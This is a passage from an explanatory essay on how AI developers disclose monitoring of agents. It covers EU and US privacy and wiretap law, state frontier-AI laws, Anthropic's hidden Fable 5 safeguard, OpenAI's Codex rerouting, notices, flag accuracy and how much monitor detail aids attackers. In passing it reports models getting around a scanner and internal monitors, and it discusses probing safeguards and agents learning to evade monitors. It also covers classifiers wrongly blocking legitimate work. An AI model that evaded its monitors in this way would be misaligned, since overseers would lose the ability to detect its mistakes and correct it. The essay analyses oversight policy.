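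If the developer is a controller, it must inform people itself, and the firm must disclose that it is passing their data to another controller and have a legal basis for doing so. Article 14 applies because the developer got the data from the firm. The developer has no contact details for most of the people in the files, so it would probably argue that informing them would take disproportionate effort. It would then have to protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information publicly available, most likely on a web page. OpenAI's current European privacy policy could not serve as that page because it excludes business customers' content. Whether or not the developer is a controller, clients are most likely to learn about the monitoring from a notice from the accountancy firm.

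### Wiretap law and AI vendors in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's general duty to inform people. Where wiretap law applies, it can have a similar effect, because an outsider needs consent from at least one participant to read a conversation.

Under federal law, the consent of one party is usually enough, unless the interception is meant to further a crime or a civil wrong. The accountancy firm is a party to its emails with clients, so its contract with the developer may be all the consent the developer needs. Federal law also lets a provider of a communication service intercept messages when doing so is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting its own rights or property. A developer that relied on this exception would have to show that access to a model is a communication service and that looking for attacks on strangers protects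 the developer's own property, and neither claim is obviously true.

California is stricter. Its 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. The act also forbids outsiders to read communications in transit without the consent of all parties. The parties are exempt from that second rule, so several lawsuits have depended on whether an AI vendor counts as an outsider or as part of the business that hired it.

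In *Ambriz v. Google*, a man who had called Verizon's customer service sued Google over its Cloud Contact Center AI, a virtual customer-service tool that he claimed had eavesdropped on the call. A federal court dismissed his first complaint in 2024. FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not* explains that the court applied an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, which covered Google as Verizon's vendor. The court let him amend the complaint and allowed the new version to proceed on 10 February 2025. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) recounts Google's argument that it had only supplied a tool to its customers and had not trained its AI on the calls. The court found that Google's ability to use the content of the calls was enough for the case to proceed.

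Other courts have required more than capability. They apply the extension test, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as treating the vendor as an outsider only if it actually used the data for its own independent purpose. The *Ambriz* court rejected that test because a different clause of the same provision already deals with use. It chose the capability test and found evidence of capability in Google's terms with the businesses that bought the tool, which allowed some use of customer-service calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI According to Federal Court*, the court stressed that an agreement with those businesses is not enough and that the consumers on the calls must also consent.

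Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a second case, in which a woman who had phoned Domino's to order pizza sued ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled the call. She alleged that ConverseNow could use callers' words to improve its products. The court again applied the capability test and let the claims proceed. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) puts statutory damages at $5,000 or more per violation, with no need to prove actual loss, so a thousand violations would come to at least $5 million.

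Both rulings came at an early stage, when courts take the plaintiff's account as true, so neither establishes that a vendor broke the law. Google could deny that it had used the calls for itself, but a developer that monitors agents by reading customers' traffic to enforce its own rules is arguably using that traffic for an independent purpose, and might lose under either test. The developer would be in a better position, at least on the question of capability, if its system let it see only an alert's category and severity.

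It is unclear how much of the accountancy firm's work this covers. A client who chats with the agent live is in much the same position as the callers in these cases. But if the agent opens a payroll file that has been on the firm's server for a month, nobody is intercepting anything in transit, so the provision on reading communications probably doesn't apply. Amazon Bedrock's requirement that an administrator accept data retention would not cover the client in a live chat, because the administrator consents only for the firm. The firm would need the client's agreement too, perhaps in its engagement letter or at the start of the chat. It would only have to make clear that an outside company may read or record the conversation, so the client could consent without learning how long the developer keeps the conversation or what happens if it is flagged.

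### Statements that mislead

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Section 5 restricts what a developer can claim about its monitoring, but it does not require the developer to publish a description of it.

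Suppose the accountancy firm uses Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and accurately advertises that its AI supplier retains no data. A client who chose the firm because of that promise might still have been misled if the firm did not mention that it keeps its own copy of the data for 30 days. If a developer promises that nobody reads conversations, the FTC could also compare that promise with the number of conversations the developer's reviewers open.

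Companies have a legal reason to be vague. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a developer that says it keeps data "as long as necessary" than one that promises to delete data after 30 days and doesn't. Omissions carry the most legal risk when they make a company's other statements misleading, so a lawyer may well advise a client to publish less.

### Safety frameworks and their redactions

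California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish some information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

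A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

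Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's or user's control. A developer's framework is therefore likely to cover classifiers for biological and cyber misuse. Accountants are more likely to encounter a monitor that checks whether an agent has mishandled a payroll file, and SB 53 does not require the developer to describe that use of the monitor.

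California requires developers to report some monitoring failures to its Office of Emergency Services, but not to customers. A developer must report within 15 days if its model deceives it to get round monitoring, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

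New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but does not apply until 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make further rules, so New York could eventually require more than California does. The law firm also warns that both statutes could conflict with a presidential order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

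California and New York both let developers redact what they publish. Under California's SB 53, a redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes nearly identical terms in New York's RAISE Act. A developer could therefore redact the threshold at which a classifier blocks a response, but readers should be able to see that it redacted a threshold for security reasons.

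The EU's equivalent is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, asks signatories to publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may leave out whatever would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives the fuller documents, but signatories don't have to describe and justify each redaction to the public, as developers must in California, so readers of a European summary may not be able to tell that something is missing.

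The code also entitles companies that build products on a model to documentation about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* puts the normal deadline for providing it at 14 days. The documentation could help an accountancy firm that builds its own agent, but it is meant for integrating the model, not for telling staff and clients how the developer monitors their traffic.

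Developers must explain redactions only in documents they publish under these laws. A help page on paused chats is not such a document, so OpenAI could leave the monitor's sampling rate off that page without mentioning the omission.

### What the accountancy firm must tell people

If the firm is in the United States, federal law does not require it or the developer to tell clients that a monitor reads their files. In California, wiretap law may require clients' consent to the monitoring of live conversations, and the state's general privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees and consumers why they collect personal information and how long they keep it. Some states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

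A firm in the EU has more to disclose. The table assumes that its agent is not high-risk.

| Fact about the developer's monitoring | Must someone tell staff and clients unasked? | Can they find out by asking? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier receives their data | Yes, at least as a category of recipient | Yes, normally by name |
| The purpose of the monitoring | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| How long the supplier keeps the data | Yes, as a period or as criteria | Yes |
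| A monitor flagged work involving them | No general duty | Probably, if the record identifies them |
| A person at the developer read their data | No general duty | Probably the date and purpose, not the reader's name |
| Which requests the monitor skips, and how often it is wrong | No | No |
| The monitor's signals and thresholds | No | Generally no |

The GDPR gives people stronger rights over fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, including the right to information about the logic involved. Losing access to an office agent for an afternoon would rarely be serious enough, but an automated ban that took away someone's livelihood might be.

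The right to ask is also harder to use than it appears in the table. An employee may have seen a session stop and can ask about it, but a client sees nothing and would have to suspect that a monitor had flagged the file before thinking to ask. If the developer is a processor, the client's request goes to the accountancy firm, which may not know that a reviewer opened the file. Anthropic keeps a log of every such access, but the firm would have to know about the log and ask Anthropic what it contains.

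## What should people be told when a safeguard acts?

An employee can see when a safeguard stops a session, but other safeguards give no visible sign. A developer can weaken an answer or pass the request to an older model, and the user may assume the result is the best the chosen model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a safeguard of this kind in 2026, and both then added notices for when it acts.

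### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology worked openly. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a message about the switch. Anthropic handled requests about developing frontier large language models (LLMs) differently. If somebody asked for help building the infrastructure to train such a model, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful.

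Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, which it later revised. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage the day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage was a standing notice for the few people who would read that far into the card, and users would receive no event notice when the safeguards acted.

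An excerpt in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives Anthropic's reasons for the restriction. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers that concerned it most were those most willing to break the terms. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that Anthropic also cited national security. It wanted to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in frontier chips and LLMs.

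Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for work in his own field. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, although they frustrated users, but asked why it had not built visible ones for AI research too. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

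Other critics cared more about whom Anthropic was restricting. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect similarly complained that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. An event notice would address Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's or Brown's.

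By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests about LLM development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company also warned Goldman that users might now see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

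Anthropic's early figures are consistent with this explanation. The company reported a visible fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, compared with 0.03% of traffic for the hidden safeguard. The comparison is rough because one session can contain many requests, and because far more people ask about cybersecurity and biology than about training frontier models.

Later evidence seems to weaken the case for secrecy. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a technical guide for customers, lists frontier LLM development among the categories where the company measured low volumes of false positives as of September. If that is right, Anthropic had a visible safeguard with few errors about three months after arguing that a hidden one was the quick way to get there. The measurement is Anthropic's own, and the guide gives no error rate.

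### Rerouting in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had faced a smaller dispute in February over Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and it came with new monitors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted" while the company calibrated its classifiers, but did not specify how they would be affected.

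OpenAI sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message about this at first, and the other versions were due to follow within days. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a customer's post on the forum Hacker News on 12 February, describes working with the new model from the morning until the afternoon, when it became much slower and felt different. The customer switched on detailed logging and found the older model's name in the record of a response, where only someone who suspected a change and knew where to look would have seen it.

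OpenAI's classifiers also flagged people by mistake. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out of the model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected later reports, including one from a developer tidying up the interface of their own software and one from a competitor in a machine-learning contest. People post when something goes wrong, so these complaints cannot show how often it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

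OpenAI first applied its checks to whole accounts, so a mistake could affect more than the request that caused it. A flagged customer could regain the newer model by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

By April, Codex users could see a banner that Vaughan quotes: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Responses may take longer." The banner gives the subject of the flags and the reason for the delay, but it doesn't identify the flagged conversations. A weaker model might also be writing the code, but Codex reports this in a separate notice, so a developer who saw only the banner might not expect worse work.

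OpenAI had always planned to tell Codex users about rerouting but launched it before the messages were ready, whereas Anthropic had intended to keep its safeguard hidden. This difference in intent made little difference to users who were affected before either company added notices.

### Error codes, fallbacks and appeals

Both companies now return a reason when they block a request through their APIs. When suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access to the model and answer each request with the error code "cyber_policy", which identifies the policy area but not what triggered the flag.

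How many people lose access depends on whether the operator uses per-user identifiers. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may suspend an entire organisation that has not set them up. For organisations that have, it can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

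A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the normal seven days end, but OpenAI sets no deadline for its reply. An appeal that took six days would barely help the accountancy firm in the week before a tax deadline.

Anthropic returns a refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and usually a short explanation, though some refusals have no category. It warns customers that harmless work can trigger most of the categories. An operator can have another model retry the request, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where it took over. For about an hour after the switch, Anthropic may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses have no marker, so the operator's software has to check the model's name and the usage record to detect the switch.

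These notices go to the operator's software, and the operator decides what the employee sees. Suppose the firm is preparing a research tax claim for a biotechnology client. The agent describes the client's laboratory work, a biology classifier flags the description, and Opus 4.8 writes the rest of the claim. Anthropic notifies the firm of the change, but if the firm's programmers didn't build a way to display the notice, the employee will approve the claim without knowing that a less capable model wrote part of it.

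Some event notices tell people what they can change. Anthropic has a category for requests that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning. These requests often come from a badly designed form or template, and Anthropic describes the usual causes and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. When OpenAI withdraws Trusted Access because of a customer's plan or security settings, OpenAI states in its notice which requirement the customer no longer meets, so the customer can fix the problem and reapply.

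Some notices don't tell recipients what they did wrong. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes a Codex user receiving the warning after ordinary work on web pages. *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* describes a banner about "suspicious activity" that suggested somebody else was using the account. That user says they followed the security instructions but stayed restricted to a weaker model and heard nothing back from support. Both accounts are unverified, and either flag may have been justified. But people who believe they have done nothing wrong can't tell from a general accusation what behaviour to change, so they can only appeal and hope for a reply.

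### Pausing an agent that may have gone wrong

An event notice has a different purpose when a monitor flags the agent's actions, because it lets the user correct the monitor's mistakes. OpenAI's session monitor for its long-running internal model alerts the user when it pauses the work, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions.

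OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative, which caused more unnecessary interruptions, and has been tuning it since. The test is evidence that the monitor detects misbehavior, but OpenAI doesn't report how often users could tell a false alarm from a real one.

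Notice is easier to justify here, because the user isn't under suspicion and often has information the monitor lacks. The employee may recognise that an unfamiliar address belongs to a client's new bookkeeper. Without an alert, the developer would have to choose between blocking a legitimate email and letting a doubtful one through.

But users can also approve an action that an alert correctly flagged. People who already accept 97% of an agent's permission prompts may treat a pause as one more prompt. The person deciding may also have little to lose. An employee in a hurry can approve the transfer of a payroll file, and if it went to a stranger, the people on the payroll would be the ones harmed.

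An agent that can read a full explanation of why the monitor stopped it might also learn how to avoid being stopped again. OpenAI reports that the model found a way around a scanner that had blocked one of its attempts. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the explanation to the user and giving the agent only an instruction to stop.

### Why people need an event notice

People need to know when a safeguard has acted so they can judge the work they receive. A refusal is annoying but obvious, whereas a deliberately weakened answer may go unnoticed. An engineer who receives one may conclude that a method does not work, or base the next month's work on that answer. A researcher comparing models could publish results for Fable 5 that partly reflect Anthropic's intervention. An agent may use the weakened answer in its next step, and the user may see only the end result.

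Event notices also help people whom no safeguard has affected. If a developer reliably reports every intervention, a user who gets a poor answer and no notice can assume the model made a mistake. Users cannot assume this if the developer hides interventions in their field of work. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard would affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but any organisation doing machine-learning work had reason to wonder whether it was affected.

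Notices also help developers find cases where a safeguard acted by mistake. A Codex user who sees that OpenAI has rerouted a request can report a false positive, and Vaughan quotes OpenAI staff replying to one such report that it would help them tune the classifier. When a safeguard is hidden, users doing legitimate work don't know there is anything to report. Anthropic's own reviewers could have checked a sample of affected requests, but they would have known less about the work than the people doing it.

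People can't contest a decision they don't know about, so an appeals process for a hidden safeguard would only help those who had already guessed that it had acted.

A notice can help the victims of an attack. If a thief is using an employee's credentials, the employee and the firm's security staff need to know about the flag, but a message shown only in the session would go to the thief. When the developer suspects account theft, it should therefore send the notice another way, such as by email to an administrator.

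### How much notice helps an attacker

The main argument against event notices, which Anthropic gave in June, is that they help attackers. An attacker trying variations of a prompt can rule out each one that is visibly refused, and an answer without a refusal probably means success. A safeguard that weakens the answer without notice removes this signal.

Hiding a safeguard makes an attack harder, but mostly for attackers who cannot check the answer. A team capable of training a frontier model could run the code it received, or ask another model the same question, and notice that something was wrong. Checking takes more work than reading an error code, and a single bad answer proves little because models make mistakes anyway, so a hidden safeguard would still slow a skilled team down. An honest user who trusts the answer and has no reason to test it is the least likely to detect the safeguard.

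Developers can make probing more expensive without hiding their safeguards. Anthropic charges for some refusals, including those for biology and frontier LLM development, even when the model has produced no output. It says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), a refused 100,000-token request would cost about $1. A thousand such requests would cost about $1,000, which might deter an amateur but not a well-funded laboratory. Honest customers also pay when the classifier wrongly flags their requests, which is presumably why Anthropic charges only in categories where it finds few false positives, and not for cybersecurity.

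Developers can also build a visible safeguard to withstand some probing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only this harmless margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and Anthropic promised to notify users whenever it blocks one.

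Anthropic's choice in June was therefore partly about who should bear the burden of stopping misuse. A hidden safeguard would affect few people, but some of them might rely on bad work without knowing it. A visible safeguard with a wide margin interrupts many more people, but they can see the problem and use another model. For most work the visible version does less damage, because a programmer who knows an answer came from Opus 4.8 loses some quality, while one who unknowingly puts weakened code into a product could lose far more.

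Anthropic also argued that a robust visible safeguard takes time to build. But it announced the visible version within days of the launch, accepting that more false positives might follow. It could also have delayed the release, or refused all requests in the category until a better classifier was ready. Both options would have had drawbacks for Anthropic and its customers, but neither would have required misleading users about the quality of the answers they received.

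Developers need not reveal everything when a safeguard acts. Telling a user that a biology classifier stopped a request helps an attacker much less than saying which sentence triggered the classifier. How much such detail weakens a monitor is a separate question.

### Statements of reasons and tipping off

Existing laws take opposite approaches to telling people when a safeguard acts. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires online services to explain their restrictions to the people affected, while money-laundering law can make it a crime to reveal that a report of suspicious activity exists.

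Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store content for their users, such as social networks. If a service restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty covers removals and suspensions, and also demotion, where a post stays up but fewer people see it. The statement must include:

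- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to make the decision or to detect the content
- the law or contract term on which the service relies
- how the user can challenge the decision

The service must send the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, provided it has the user's contact details. The statement must be precise enough, within reason, for the user to appeal effectively. The act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, so services can block spammers without sending each one an explanation.

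In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act by not properly explaining a restriction to the user it affected. X had limited the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a researcher, in 2023 after its automated systems wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual abuse. In the post, he had shared a news article about a proposed EU law on the subject.

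Demotion resembles the original Fable safeguard because in both cases the service appears to work normally while the user gets less from it. It is unclear whether Article 17 covers AI agents, since it concerns restrictions on content that users supply to a hosting service, and a model's answer is not supplied by the user. A developer that bans an account over files stored there would be closer to the situations the act describes. Even if Article 17 does not apply to agents, its list is a workable model for an event notice, and it includes nothing about a classifier's signals or thresholds.

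The accountancy firm's partners will already know a case where the opposite rule applies and the client must not be told. In the UK, an accountant who suspects that a client is laundering money must report it, usually through a nominated colleague, to the National Crime Agency. Telling the client about the report is a crime if it is likely to prejudice an investigation, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. EU law also forbids accountants to tell clients about such reports, and US law forbids a bank to tell the people involved that it has reported their transaction. A warning could give criminals time to move the money or destroy evidence.

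Secrecy of this kind can hurt people who may be innocent. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, because it suspected money laundering, and would not tell him why. Shah claimed that this led the authorities in Zimbabwe to act against his investments there and cost him more than $300 million. The High Court in London rejected his claim in 2012, so the law in effect placed the risk of a mistaken suspicion on the customer.

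Developers can make a similar case for silence when they report a user to the police or help with an investigation. The argument does not extend to an ordinary classifier block, where the developer only wants to stop the model from helping, so usually no public authority is investigating and there is no evidence to protect. Tipping-off rules also apply to reports to a public body, under a law that limits the secrecy. Anthropic decided on its own to hide its safeguard, and no outside body received a report of each use.

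Even money-laundering law leaves room for some notice. EU rules require firms to tell new clients, in general terms, that they process personal data to prevent money laundering. A client can also see that a payment has not arrived, even though the bank can't explain why, and the bank doesn't issue a receipt for a payment it is holding back. A developer could likewise tell users whenever a safeguard changes their service, while keeping any report to the police confidential. Some suspects would guess that they had been reported, as some bank customers do.

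The accountancy firm would also have to be careful with automatic notices to its clients. If its agent flagged a client's transactions as possible money laundering, notifying the client could amount to tipping off. Such alerts should go to the firm's compliance officer.

### How often a flag is right

The wording of a notice should depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. That probability can be much lower than the monitor's accuracy suggests.

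If 10 out of 10,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions will flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,990 harmless sessions, it adds about 50 false positives, so only about 15% of its roughly 59 flags are correct. Most of its flags are wrong even though it clears 99.5% of harmless sessions, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one.

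The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 100 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful, the same monitor would flag 90 of them along with about 50 harmless ones, and about 65% of its flags would be right. With only 10 harmful sessions, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.09% for even half its flags to be right. A second check on flagged sessions can also help. With 10 harmful sessions and the original 0.5% rate, a check that kept 90% of the true flags and cleared 90% of the false ones would leave about 8 true flags and 5 false ones, so roughly 62% would be right. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which may not hold if both are models that react to the same alarming words.

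At a 0.5% error rate, an employee at the accountancy firm who runs five sessions a day would receive a false flag about every 40 working days, and 200 such employees would receive five a day in total. In practice the errors would cluster, because the employee who handles the biotechnology client would trigger a biology classifier far more often than a colleague who handles restaurants. Repeated flags on one account are therefore weaker evidence of misuse than they look, since they may all come from the same mistake about one client's files.

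Readers cannot tell how often a category's flags are right from Anthropic's statement that it has low volumes of false positives. A classifier with 50 false positives in 10,000 sessions might reasonably count as having few, but the share of its flags that are correct also depends on the number of true positives, which Anthropic has not published.

The monitor may still be worth running despite these figures, because preventing one cyberattack may justify interrupting 50 sessions. But a notice accusing the recipient of misuse would be false about 85% of the time in the original example. A notice should describe what the developer knows when sending it, which is often only that software found a resemblance to something harmful.

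| What has happened | Wording that overstates or misleads | Wording that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked one request | "You violated our biology policy." | "An automated check for biological risks stopped this request. It can stop legitimate work." |
| A less capable model took over | "Responses may take longer." | "Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest of this answer after an automated safety check." |
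| A monitor paused the agent | "Suspicious activity detected." | "The agent may be about to do something you didn't ask for. Check this action before it continues." |
| Software flagged an account several times | "We have detected cyber abuse." | "Automated checks flagged these three sessions. Nobody has reviewed them yet." |
| A person confirmed misuse | "Your account was flagged." | "A reviewer found that these requests broke this rule. You can appeal here." |

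If a person has read the work and reached a decision, the user needs to know that. A user told only that an account "was flagged" might assume that the flag was another software error.

The recipient also needs to know what happens next. The Decoder reports that Anthropic can keep prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for up to two years if it flags a policy violation, instead of the usual 30 days. If a false positive on a client's file could lead to this longer retention, a notice that mentioned only the blocked request would leave out the consequence that mattered most to the client. The firm would need to know whether the longer period applied and how to get the flag corrected.

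It is harder to decide whether a notice should include an estimate of how often such flags are right. A developer can measure how many flags its reviewers overturn, but it can't count the harmful sessions its monitor missed, and the share of correct flags would vary between an accountancy firm and a security company. If employees read that 85% of alerts are false, they may start dismissing all of them. When a monitor pauses an agent, it is more useful to tell the employee which file the agent was about to send, and to what address, than to give a percentage.

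## How much detail can be disclosed without weakening the monitoring?

Developers can disclose anything from the bare fact that they monitor agents to the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request. The table lists eight kinds of disclosure, roughly from least to most detailed, and what each offers to honest people and to those who want to misuse the model.

| Disclosure | What a user or operator gains | What a person with bad intent gains |
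|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exists | Can decide what to give the agent | Almost nothing, since most would assume it |
| Its purpose | Knows whether it looks for misuse, agents' mistakes or both | A general idea of which subjects attract attention |
| The data it reads | Can keep some files away from the agent and inform clients | Can infer what it does not read |
| Retention and human access | Can make accurate promises about deletion and confidentiality | An idea of how far back an investigation could look |
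| Consequences and appeal | Can plan for interruptions and get mistakes corrected | Knows what getting caught would cost |
| Measured error rates | Can judge how much weight to give a flag, or the lack of one | Can find the weakest areas, if the figures are detailed |
| Share of traffic that people review | Can estimate the chance that a stranger reads a client's file | Can estimate the chance that a person notices |
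| Signals and thresholds | Can avoid false flags and contest them precisely | Knows what to change |

### Where the balance changes

Developers already disclose everything in the table down to consequences and appeals, at least for some products, and this seems to weaken the monitoring very little. Anthropic publishes its 30-day retention period even though it keeps the data to connect attempts that an attacker has spread out. Honest customers gain much more from these facts than attackers do. Without them, the accountancy firm can't tell its clients how long a supplier keeps their files or who might read them.

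Disclosure can also deter attackers. Someone who learns that an attack may lead to a ban or a police report might give up, or might move to a developer that monitors less. If they move, the first developer is protected but the public is no safer.

An accurate list of the data a monitor reads is harmless if the monitor reads everything, but otherwise it reveals the gaps. Operators sometimes need to know about those gaps anyway. OpenAI tells them that it does not apply its misalignment monitor to one of its interfaces, so a firm using that interface knows to rely on its own checks. Operators have no reason to defeat that monitor, because it mostly protects them from their agents' mistakes. Disclosing a gap in a misuse monitor is riskier, because the people the monitor is meant to stop would be among those most interested in the gap.

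Some error rates are safer to disclose than others. A false-positive rate measures how often the monitor flags harmless traffic, so it is of little use to an attacker, but the accountancy firm can use it to plan for interruptions. A miss rate measures how much harmful activity gets past the monitor. An operator can use an overall miss rate to decide whether to keep its own approval steps, and an attacker would learn little from it about where to aim. A breakdown by subject or technique would reveal the monitor's weakest areas. OpenAI kept to a general statement when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in tests.

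The effect of publishing a miss rate also depends on the number, because a low rate discourages misuse and a high one encourages it. A developer may therefore want to publish only low rates. Customers and attackers could then take an unpublished rate as a sign that the monitoring is weak.

The case for secrecy is strongest for signals and thresholds. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, illustrate this with tax audits. The US tax authority may look for entries on a tax return that have been associated with evasion in the past. If it published a list of them, tax cheats would change those entries, which would then stop predicting evasion.

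Disclosure weakens some signals more than others. Kroll and colleagues expect people to game a weak proxy, which is easy to alter, more than a feature close to what the institution wants to measure. OpenAI loses little by disclosing that its misalignment monitor looks for mishandled data, because an employee who avoids a flag by not letting the agent send a payroll file to a stranger has prevented the kind of harm the monitor is meant to catch. A phrase that is common among attackers is only a proxy, and would lose most of its value as a signal once people knew the monitor looked for it.

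Precise rules also go out of date. Kroll and colleagues note that designers keep changing spam filters and search rankings as people adapt to them, and that some machine-learning systems update themselves after every decision. A notice that gave a classifier's threshold could be wrong within weeks, but a description of the classifier's purpose might stay accurate for years.

Disclosure therefore probably begins to help attackers more than honest users when it includes detailed miss rates, and it clearly does when it includes a misuse classifier's thresholds and proxy signals. The exact point is a judgement, because nobody can count the attacks that a disclosure would make possible, and it also depends on the possible harm. A developer can reveal more about a monitor that protects payroll files than about one that looks for requests for help with pathogens, where a single successful attack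 could be catastrophic. Users rarely want to defeat a monitor that catches their agent's mistakes, although an agent that read about the monitor might behave differently.

It is harder to decide whether a developer can safely disclose the share of traffic that people review. Suppose a developer's staff read one session in 10,000. The accountancy firm's 200 employees run a total of about 1,000 sessions a day, so someone outside the firm would read one of them roughly every ten working days. A client might well want to know that. Whether publishing the figure would encourage misuse depends on how many reviewers the developer has.

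### Why a classifier is unlike a cipher

Many security engineers distrust any system that depends on keeping its method secret. Their view goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret shared by the sender and the recipient, has to stay hidden. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later phrased this assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

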